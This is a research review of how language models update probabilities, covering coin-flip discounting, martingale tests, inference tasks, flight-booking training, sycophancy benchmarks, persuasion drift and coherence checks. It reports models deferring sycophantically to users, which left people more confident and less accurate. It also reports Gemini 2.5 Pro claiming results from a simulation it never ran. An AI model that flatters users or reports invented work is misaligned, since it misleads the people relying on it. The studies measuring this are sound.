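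| Order of the flips | Heads count as | Tails count as | Estimate for heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any order, no discount | 7 | 3 | 0.667 |
| Seven heads, then three tails, γ = 0.9 | 3.80 | 2.71 | 0.56 |
| Three tails, then seven heads, γ = 0.9 | 5.22 | 1.30 | 0.73 |

Most of the γ values that Gupta and colleagues fitted were below 0.9. They ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. In a long sequence, the latest flip carries 1 − γ of the total weight, which is 9% for that Mistral model and 69% for that Gemma model, so the Gemma model mostly echoes the last result. Both studies report that instruction tuning generally strengthens the discount, but in the coin experiment this held for Gemma and Llama and not for Mistral.

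A constant discount also limits how high a model's confidence can go. At 0.9, the combined weight of the flips never exceeds ten, so even a thousand heads in a row could not raise the estimate above 11/12, or about 0.92. But under the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personas, the combined weight keeps growing.

Discounting older evidence is sensible when the thing being estimated may change. If someone might have swapped the coin, the early flips may have come from a different one. Facts learned on the same day can also go out of date at different rates. A soil reading from three weeks ago is a poor guide to today's soil, but a remark made that day that the study faces north is still reliable. A rational reasoner would discount each fact according to how quickly it goes out of date, which is impossible with a single constant for all facts.

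This also limits what the two studies show. Both fitted γ to sequences that changed halfway through, where any model that adapted quickly would get a value below 1. They don't show whether the models would also give less weight to older flips if told that the coin never changes. A tester could check by telling them this and then shuffling the flips.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on coins with a constant 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. The models received 100 flips, one per message. Their estimates moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' estimates often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The smaller models also gave visibly different estimates when the same flips arrived in a single prompt.

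Discounting can't explain the overshoot, because for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, a discounted estimate that starts at 50% will on average lie between 50% and 75%. The wording of the question might explain it. Samanta and colleagues asked the model to predict the next flip and took the probability of "heads" as its estimate of the bias. Answering "heads" every time gives the most correct predictions for such a coin, so a probability near 100% could reflect a sensible choice of answer rather than an overconfident belief.

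### A test that needs no right answer

Exchangeability has a consequence that a tester can check without knowing the true probabilities. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain it with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the other 50. The invented patients contain no information about the drug. Averaged over many simulated continuations, the model's forecast for the hundredth patient should therefore equal its forecast for the fifty-first. This is the martingale property, and it must hold for every number of steps *k*:

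$$p(x_{n+1}=x \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = p(x_{n+k}=x \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

The predicted probability of recovery can change over a single simulated series of patients, but its average across many simulations must stay the same. If the model gives the next patient a 60% chance of recovery, but gives the last simulated patient a 70% chance on average, its estimate has risen because of patients it made up. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

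Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. In one experiment, the models saw 50 zeros and ones and continued the sequence. Over 25 further steps, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 steps, more of them drifted. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 drifted clearly over 50 steps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test using short written records of whether patients had a symptom and a disease. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

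The short runs are better evidence for that conclusion. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100, so almost any approximation will show errors in long runs. Falck and colleagues mostly used short runs for this reason.

A model can pass the test and still be sensitive to order. In the version of discounting that Gupta and colleagues used, the prior fades along with the evidence. With γ at 0.9, seven heads followed by three tails give an estimate of 0.58, and the reverse order gives 0.77. Starting from 0.58, a simulated head raises the estimate to 0.63 and a simulated tail lowers it to 0.50. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.58, so there is no drift. To detect sensitivity to order, a tester has to shuffle the real observations. Falck and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty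 shrinks at the proper rate as data accumulate, and a model that keeps discounting old evidence should fail that check. Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5.

The usual design of a language model doesn't guarantee exchangeability, because the network receives information about each token's position. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) explains why this property matters. By de Finetti's theorem, if the probability a predictor gives to an unlimited series of observations doesn't depend on their order, it predicts exactly as if it had a prior over some hidden quantity and updated it by Bayes' rule. Order needs to be irrelevant only for whole observations, such as patients or documents, since shuffling the words inside them would destroy their meaning.

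In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt reduced the drift, and so did training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

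Stable probabilities were not necessarily accurate. On a test of common sense, the pooled answers were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers asked the question once. Adding the five drawn answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Kim and colleagues also measured calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. With the drawn answers included, training reduced this error from 0.197 to 0.067 on the common-sense questions but raised it from 0.128 to 0.157 on a set of academic questions. They acknowledge that removing drift makes a model consistent with itself but doesn't ensure that its probabilities match the world.

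### Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld

Filbry and colleagues tested whether newer models can both choose experiments and learn from the results. They first checked that capable models' probabilities mostly add up within one conversation, which a later section covers. They then used two tasks, one for each kind of reference.

In Twenty Questions, the model had to identify one of 40 animals by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. It could consider any animal, so it kept a list of candidates and revised it each round. Filbry and colleagues based the reference on the model's own judgements. They asked it how well each answer fitted each animal and calculated what those judgements implied together.

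ProteinWorld is an invented science in which the correct probabilities can be computed independently of the model. Each of five worlds had eight types of protein with made-up names, eight hidden attributes and six possible experiments. Each protein was the right answer once, which made 40 runs. The prompt stated the prior and every probability distribution, and the model had to give the probability of each protein after each experiment. In the simple version, an experiment revealed one attribute exactly, and a standard formula gave the likelihoods. In the hard version, the attributes depended on one another and the readings were noisy. No formula existed for this version, so the correct probabilities had to come from simulating many random cases.

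The researchers compared each model with two ideal reasoners. One received the same evidence as the model, which isolates the model's errors in updating its beliefs. The other also chose its own experiments, which shows how much harm those errors do, since a model with distorted beliefs will choose less useful experiments.

Five open models answered without reasoning first. In both tasks, they diverged widely from the exact answer after only a few experiments. By the end, all of them gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than the ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. In Twenty Questions, some of the weaker models gave the right answer almost no probability.

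The stronger models tended to rank the proteins correctly but get their probabilities wrong. In one small example, a single reading left two candidates. The exact probabilities were 96.7% and 3.3%, but Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%, a KL divergence of about 0.32. With reasoning switched on, it gave the exact probabilities.

The model failed in ProteinWorld partly because it had to work out several bell curves without writing anything down. Difficulty with calculation explains less of its failure in Twenty Questions, where the answers are yes or no, such as whether a bird swims, and combining them takes little arithmetic.

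Three of the models could also reason before they answered. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, reasoning brought their divergence close to zero however many experiments they had run, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner throughout. The few remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off when the model reached its token limit. In Twenty Questions, all three improved greatly, and Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The models often used thousands of extra tokens checking an answer that was already correct.

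Reasoning was not enough for the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation, but had no way to run one. These are its answers in one example with four proteins and two experiments:

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
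| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |
| KL divergence (approximate) | 1.1 | 4.9 | under 0.01 | |

In the first column, the model described a simulation it could not have run and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned about which proteins could have produced the readings. It replaced varying attributes with their averages, which led it to rule out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being right. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation and came very close to the reference. Across all 40 runs, it matched the ideal reasoner when it had code. Gemma 4 31B, in the same position without code, recognised that it could not run a simulation and used approximations, so not all reasoning models invent results in this situation.

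Developers have built systems that track probabilities outside the model, assuming the model can't do this reliably. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models did about as well when they updated the probabilities themselves, and suggest that such systems may no longer need to enforce this separation so strictly.

### Calculating on request and updating unprompted

ProteinWorld is close to an exam question, because the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihoods and asks for the posterior. The fig owner gives one fact and no numbers, and asks for advice. The model has to notice that dry soil bears on the diagnosis, judge how strongly, and adjust its advice accordingly. A model could do the first task perfectly and still do the second poorly.

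Samanta and colleagues found a gap of this kind. In one of their tasks, a model received a user's ratings of anonymously labelled films, inferred which of four types of user had written them, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately but did not reliably make better predictions. Predictions sometimes improved when the model was asked to assume the inferred type, which suggests that the models had the information but did not always use it. Some gap between the models and the Bayesian reference was inevitable, because the reference had fuller rating tables.

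*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models update their beliefs without being asked to. A model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user with fixed but unstated preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. Nobody mentions probabilities, but to do well the model has to infer the user's preferences from the choices.

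An ideal Bayesian assistant chose correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, where guessing would give 33%. Most of the models hardly improved. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B did best, rising from 45% to 58%. Human participants also fell far short of the ideal, going from 39% to 47%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds helped much. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* mentions that one shortcut untrained models take is assuming everyone wants the cheapest option.

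Neither Samanta and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues tested reasoning models, the kind that did well in ProteinWorld. The difference in results could come from the models as much as from the tasks, so it is too early to conclude that models can calculate but not update. A fair comparison would give one reasoning model the same evidence in both forms. For the fig, a tester could ask "What should I do?" in one copy of the conversation and "How likely is each cause?" in another, then check whether the advice suits the probabilities.

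### Training a model to update

Qiu and colleagues also tried to repair the fault. They trained three small models on conversations between users and a booking assistant, in two versions. In one, the assistant always recommended the flight that the user went on to choose. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, it was the ideal Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The figures show accuracy after the first and fifth rounds:

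| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Models trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant, which sometimes guesses wrong, did better than models trained to imitate a teacher that always knows the right answer. Suppose a user's first choice is both the cheapest flight and the shortest. The conversation doesn't yet show whether price or duration mattered, but the teacher that knows the answer still recommends the right flight next time, and the student can't learn from the text how it did so. The Bayesian assistant's guess depends only on what the student can also see. Qiu and colleagues had expected that imitating such guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain when it should.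 The improvement carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping for real products, where the exact Bayesian answer would be hard to write down.

A model can imitate a Bayesian's choices without holding a Bayesian's beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the trained models, mainly Gemma 2 9B, to test whether they act like the ideal assistant, represent the same beliefs, use those beliefs, and turn them into choices correctly.

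The model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, and the one trained on correct answers did so 69% of the time. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either figure. This is encouraging evidence of exchangeability, though individual answers could have changed while the averages stayed about the same.

Simple classifiers could read the user's likely preferences from the middle layers of both trained models, and more accurately from the one trained on Bayesian guesses. To test whether the models used this information, Tsvilodub and colleagues altered it by inserting the internal activity typical of, for example, a user who wants short flights. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the ideal assistant's would have and stayed the same otherwise. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77% and the model trained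 on correct answers scored 52%, where chance was about 50%. The second model therefore appeared to encode the user's preferences but hardly use them. Inserting random activity of the same strength had almost no effect.

The researchers then calculated the best recommendation from the beliefs they had decoded from each model. Agreement with the ideal assistant rose only from 84% to 86% for the model with the Bayesian teacher, compared with 69% to 78% for the other model. The model with the Bayesian teacher was therefore already using its beliefs about as well as possible, and most of its remaining disagreement with the ideal assistant came from the beliefs themselves. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe it as being as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, but not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

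They also asked whether the model revises a running estimate after each round, as the formula for sequential updating suggests, or gathers all the evidence afresh when it has to answer. To test this, they blocked the flow of information between parts of the text so that only one route remained at a time. Agreement with the ideal assistant fell to 56% when the model could only pass an estimate from round to round, and to 68% when it could only collect the evidence at the end. This favours the second route, but only tentatively, because both restrictions lowered agreement. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that models rebuild their representation of a task just before each answer. If so, a model whose probabilities shift smoothly from turn to turn may be forming a new belief each time instead of revising an earlier one.

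## Separating evidence from persuasion and deference

In the flight-booking tests, the model learned from the user's choices, but more often a user just disagrees with the model's answer. That disagreement can be evidence, so a model that changes its answer is not necessarily making a mistake.

### When an opinion is evidence

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 60%, and a user who is right about such things 70% of the time denies it. She would deny it 30% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false, so Bayes' rule gives:

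$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{denial}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7} \approx 0.39$$

The model's confidence should fall to 39%, so it should now side with the user. A fall to 10% would be justified only if she were right about 93% of the time. Her reliability doesn't justify the extra 29 points, so they are sycophancy. The calculation also assumes that her opinion rests on evidence the model has not already counted. If the model treated each repetition of her opinion as new evidence, its confidence would wrongly fall to 11% by the third time she stated it.

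Whether a reply is rational depends on what the model could know at the time. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) point out in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that credible evidence can lead to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. Counting only switches from right to wrong answers therefore doesn't measure sycophancy.

An experiment can supply the missing reliability figure by telling the model how accurate its adviser is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. When they hid Gemma's first answer from it, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule allows, on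 average, while supporting advice raised it 1.1 times as much. If opposing advice had 2.6 times the Bayesian effect, the 60% in the example would fall to about 6%. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice provides no information, yet Gemma switched its answer more than half the time after such advice if its confidence had been below 77%.

In an ordinary chat, the model can see its earlier answer. When Gemma could see its answer, it switched answers after opposing advice 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. With no advice, seeing its answer left its confidence 21 points too high. When Gemma saw both its answer and opposing advice, its overreaction to the advice partly cancelled this error, leaving its confidence about 9 points too high on average. Testing only this combination would have shown a slight bias toward the earlier answer but not how strongly Gemma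 reacted to contradiction.

### Comparing the user with a third party

We usually aren't told how accurate a real user is, so *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares how a model responds to the same opinion from two sources. The first version of the prompt asks the model how probable an outcome is, given some evidence. The second adds that a person with a common first name believes the outcome will happen, and the third has the user write "I believe" instead. Any extra change in the model's estimate between the second and third versions counts as deference to the user, because the opinion is the same in both.

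They used three tasks without clear-cut answers: predicting how a partly finished negotiation or argument would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it would be acceptable in a given country. These are the average changes in log odds when they asked for a probability directly:

| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Extra effect if the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
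| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

An extra 1.16 would move a model from 50% to 76%, while an extra 0.07 would move it only to 52%. Most of GPT-4o mini's movement came from being shown an opinion, regardless of whose it was. Comparing the user's opinion only with no opinion would have made all of that movement look like deference.

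The comparison works best when the user knows no more than the stranger. The owner of the fig has touched its soil, so a model that trusts her over a stranger called James may be reasoning well.

BASIL also measures whether deference moves a model further from the posterior implied by its own estimates, the same kind of reference used in Twenty Questions. Suppose a model's estimates imply a 67% chance of drought, but it says 55%. If the user adds that she believes it is drought and the model moves to 65%, its error shrinks from 12 points to 2. Had it started at 75% and moved to 85%, its error would have grown from 8 points to 18. In the results, deference likewise increased the error of models that had over-updated and usually reduced it for those that had under-updated. Atwell and colleagues call the improvement a "compensatory distortion", since the model gets closer to the reference for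 a bad reason. If the user had blamed overwatering, the same deference would have increased the under-updating model's error.

An estimate that is already too high becomes less accurate if it rises, which explains part of this result. The posterior was also calculated without the user's opinion, so a shift away from it counts as error even if her opinion justifies the shift. The overall effect was small. The models' typical error ranged from 20 to 45 percentage points without any opinion in the prompt, and adding the user's opinion changed it by at most 6 points.

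Atwell and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent estimates. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model became more even-handed partly because it also began deferring to third parties.

### How closely replies follow the user

People rarely ask a chat model for a percentage. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure deference in ordinary prose. They took 349 factual claims and had other models write 32 prompts about each, ranging from sceptical to convinced. Two judge models then estimated how strongly each prompt, and each reply to it, supported the claim. The score comes from the slope β in this equation, where *v* is the support in the prompt, *c* is the support in the reply, and α allows for how plausible the claim is to begin with:

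$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{v}{1-v}$$

The score is the average slope across the claims, multiplied by 100. At a score of zero, the reply gives the claim the same support whatever the user seems to believe. For a claim the model would otherwise put at 50%, a score of 28 means that the model's expressed belief rises from 40% to 60% as the user's rises from 20% to 80%. To keep evidence out of the comparison, Botas and colleagues chose subjects on which users were unlikely to know anything new and discarded prompts that contained new facts or arguments.

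| Flagship model, August 2026 | Discussing the claim | Carrying out a task that assumes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models in the study deferred more when the user gave them a task. Accepting a user's premise is often harmless, as when someone wants talking points for a debate, so the researchers kept only tasks in which accuracy clearly mattered. One user asked for signs that included a health claim with an exaggerated number. Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 corrected it and wrote the signs.

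The ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. It stayed much the same when the researchers changed the judges, but one judge gave task scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other. Each test is also a single message, so it can't show whether a model gives way after several messages, or whether sycophancy in one turn makes it more likely in the next.

A deferential model can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly. If it would have agreed with her whatever she believed, its agreement is not evidence that she is right. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that a Bayesian user who mistakes such replies for independent evidence grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. They tested this by asking 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three were even. Of those who got further examples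 from default GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. The default model also inflated people's confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses.

### Stubbornness can look like independence

A model that never changed its answers would have a perfect Pander Score, as Botas and colleagues acknowledge. Shapira and colleagues therefore measured how models respond to good sources as well as to users. They used multiple-choice questions, half of which the model had first answered wrongly. The prompt endorsed the correct answer to those questions and a wrong answer to the rest. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted only 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, while Sonnet adopted 98%.

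Instructions to resist the user also made the models less responsive to reliable sources. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy, and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often but accepted fewer correct answers from credible sources, while their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. When the researchers used no examples of sycophancy and searched instead for weights that support updating on reliable sources, they found about a third of those 1,000 weights again.

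This suggests that factual sycophancy is partly a general tendency to believe what is in the context. In the same study, models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose, and usually sided with a trustworthy source when it contradicted the user. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer did little to change how much they followed the user. This is evidence against a calculated attempt to please the user, but training on human approval could still have taught the models to agree with users regardless of who reads the answer.

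The effect of disagreement also depends on its form. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models on short moral stories. Some messages asserted the opposite verdict, and others only questioned the model's answer. A fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in a control without the message, while a mild challenge added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten of the models, rankings based on the two kinds of message were almost unrelated, so a single sycophancy score can hide which kind of message changes a model's verdict.

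The effects were about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own answers were evenly split. Good reasoning would produce some of that difference. In the opening example, a model at 60% should change sides after the denial, whereas one at 80% should fall to 63% and keep its answer. We need probabilities, not just a count of changed answers, to tell whether a model that switched on a close call updated correctly or overreacted.

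### Beliefs before and after debate and reading

Longer exposure raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to do, and then asked again. In the debate and persuasion tests, two models discussed moral dilemmas and whether to answer potentially unsafe requests for up to ten rounds. In the other tests, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched the subject online, then answered survey questions on matters such as gun control. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or action implied a position. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed, followed by the percentage of actions:

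| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | | | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
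| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

GPT-5 changed more than half of its stated positions after debate, and Grok 4 changed more than a quarter after reading texts from the opposing side. Geng and colleagues treat such shifts as a hidden risk because users may not notice them. The figures don't show how many of the changes were mistakes. Arguments contain reasons, and nobody can calculate how far a good argument should move a model on a moral dilemma. GPT-5 changed most when the persuader offered information (72.7%) and least when it appealed to values (60.8%). This is consistent with reasons having some influence, although the persuader's facts could have been wrong.

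The debate format adds another influence. The researchers told each debater to take a side, so by the end its context held many paragraphs of its own advocacy. A model might keep to that side just because its earlier turns were in the history, regardless of which side had the better arguments. The safety questions were also ones on which the two models had initially disagreed, so they were more likely to be close calls, where answers change easily.

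A model may also change its answer simply because it is asked twice. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated political positions after research, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the 13.5% it changed after reading. Stated positions also tended to move towards the politics of the text, which random variation would not produce. The changes in actions are weaker evidence of influence. GPT-5 changed about 10% of its actions after either reading or research, and Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a quarter. Because the rates after the two activities are so similar, they could largely reflect how often these models choose differently when they repeat a task.

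Geng and colleagues tried to find out which parts of the reading mattered. When they hid the 200 sentences most closely related to each survey topic, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its positions after reading conservative texts, the same share as with the full texts. They infer that the general framing of the reading caused the shift. But when Grok 4 read only the ten most relevant sentences, it changed 77% of its positions, so a small amount of relevant text was nearly as effective. This test covered only ten survey topics and six texts.

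### Controls that separate the causes

The simplest control is to ask again without adding any argument. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, ran several such controls on six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They counted how often a model gave up a correct answer:

| Text between the two answers | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
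| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines, each from a numbered "person" | 57.4% |
| The same lines, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the shift came from the repeated answer, and attributing it to unnamed people slightly reduced the effect. A debate experiment needs the same comparisons. If repeating a conclusion for ten rounds without any argument shifts GPT-5 as much as ten rounds of argument, the arguments contributed little.

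Even deleting the pushback may not give a fair baseline if the recorded first answer was unusual for the model. Huang and Zhang put an answer in the history that the model itself had given in fewer than half of its attempts. Most models then returned to their usual answer almost regardless of what the user wrote. A tester who sampled only one initial answer could mistake this return for persuasion, so testers need to sample each position many times before the debate as well as after it.

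A tester can check whether reasons matter by using questions with known answers and varying the quality of the argument while keeping its conclusion and length the same. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that rebuttals that changed a model's answer were better reasoned than the original answers, but only by 0.89 points on a 25-point scale. Casual, assertive rebuttals succeeded most often. *Who Flips?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the model writes an argument for a wrong answer in one session and is then shown it in another. The argument contains no facts from outside the model, so a switch is hard to justify as learning something new.

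Researchers could measure how much arguing a case influences a model by assigning the debaters' sides at random and having a fresh copy of the model read the finished debate. If the debaters end up closer to their assigned sides than the reader does, arguing those sides has influenced them.

Finally, the tester could withdraw an argument and see whether the model returns to its earlier position. The model should return only if nothing else supports the new position. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) reports that models tend to change their answers after support is withdrawn, even when the answers remain justified. The test therefore needs both cases where other good reasons remain and cases where none do.

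### Whether the change levels off

A model that shifts during a long conversation need not keep shifting. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared three open models with GPT-4.1 over about eight to ten turns. In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a chattier style. In the other, they played customers with fixed goals. At each turn, the researchers measured the KL divergence between each model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. The divergence fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing steadily. Reminding the simulated customers of their goals lowered it by 6% to 12%.

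Dongre and colleagues describe a restoring force that pulls a model back when it strays too far. They fitted a line relating each change in divergence to the level before it, and the slope for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B was between −0.96 and −1.25. But independent random fluctuations around a fixed average would also give a slope of −1, since an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. The data are evidence against steady growth in divergence over a few turns, but they don't establish a restoring force.

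They also don't contradict the findings on debate. GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the model under test, so the divergence would have stayed flat if both had changed their views in the same way. The tasks concerned instructions and goals, which a later section covers, rather than opinions on moral or political questions. Divergence can also be large but stable if a model changes its position and then keeps the new one. Similarly, when Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds, most of the change in stated positions came early, while the models' actions kept changing as the conversations grew longer.

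## Testing whether answers agree across questions and conversations

Asking a model the same question before and after a debate shows whether its answer has changed, but some contradictions appear only across different questions. If a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and, in another chat, a 55% chance of not winning, at least one figure is wrong, whatever the election result. Coherence tests don't require a known correct answer, so they work on forecasts and even on preferences.

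### Dutch books

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. If it treats these probabilities as fair prices, it should pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets that each pay $1 if their outcome occurs. Only one ticket will pay out, so the seller is certain to make 10 cents. This is the simplest form of a Dutch book. Another of de Finetti's theorems shows that a set of probabilities is safe from all such bets exactly when it fits some consistent probability distribution.

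Filbry and colleagues checked models' forecasts of political, economic and technological events against three rules. These are some of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate chats:

| Rule | What it requires | A violation by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | China blockades Taiwan by a given date: 35%. It does not: 88% |
| Monotonicity | An event is at least as probable as any narrower event it includes | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass: 60%. At least 75%: 80% |
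| Extensionality | Two descriptions of one event get the same probability | A conflict causes at least 1,000 deaths: 3%. Its death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

Each violation allows a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. At its own prices, the model would buy the "at least 75%" ticket for 80 cents and sell the "at least 70%" ticket for 60 cents, losing 20 cents. If Russia controls 75% or more, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel out. If Russia controls less than 70%, neither ticket pays. If Russia controls at least 70% but less than 75%, the model owes another dollar.

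The researchers tested three models on ten scenarios for each rule: Gemini, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, which does not reason before answering. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the violation rate exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked related questions one after another in a single chat, with the earlier answers visible, the rate fell sharply for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and one scenario out of 30 for Gemma.

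The rates for separate chats make the models look worse than they are. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness. A model whose answers varied by a few points around a coherent average would nearly always fail normalisation, which requires two sampled answers to add up to exactly 100%. Each monotonicity scenario had six thresholds, and a single reversal counted as a violation.

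A few questions were also faulty. One pair asked whether Elon Musk would be removed as head of Tesla and whether he would still hold the post on a certain date. He could resign, which would make both answers "no", so a coherent forecaster could give probabilities that add up to less than 100%. Another pair treated a court "blocking" a rule and "striking it down" as the same event, although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Both conditions used the same questions, so these faults do not explain why the models did so much better in a single chat.

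### Reasoning from earlier answers or matching them

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that separate chats could share. In their view, the earlier answers give the model what it needs to reason consistently. Another possible explanation is that the model only makes its answer fit the numbers already in the context. Once "35%" is there, the model can get "65%" by subtraction, without using any information about Taiwan. Goldstein left open which explanation is right.

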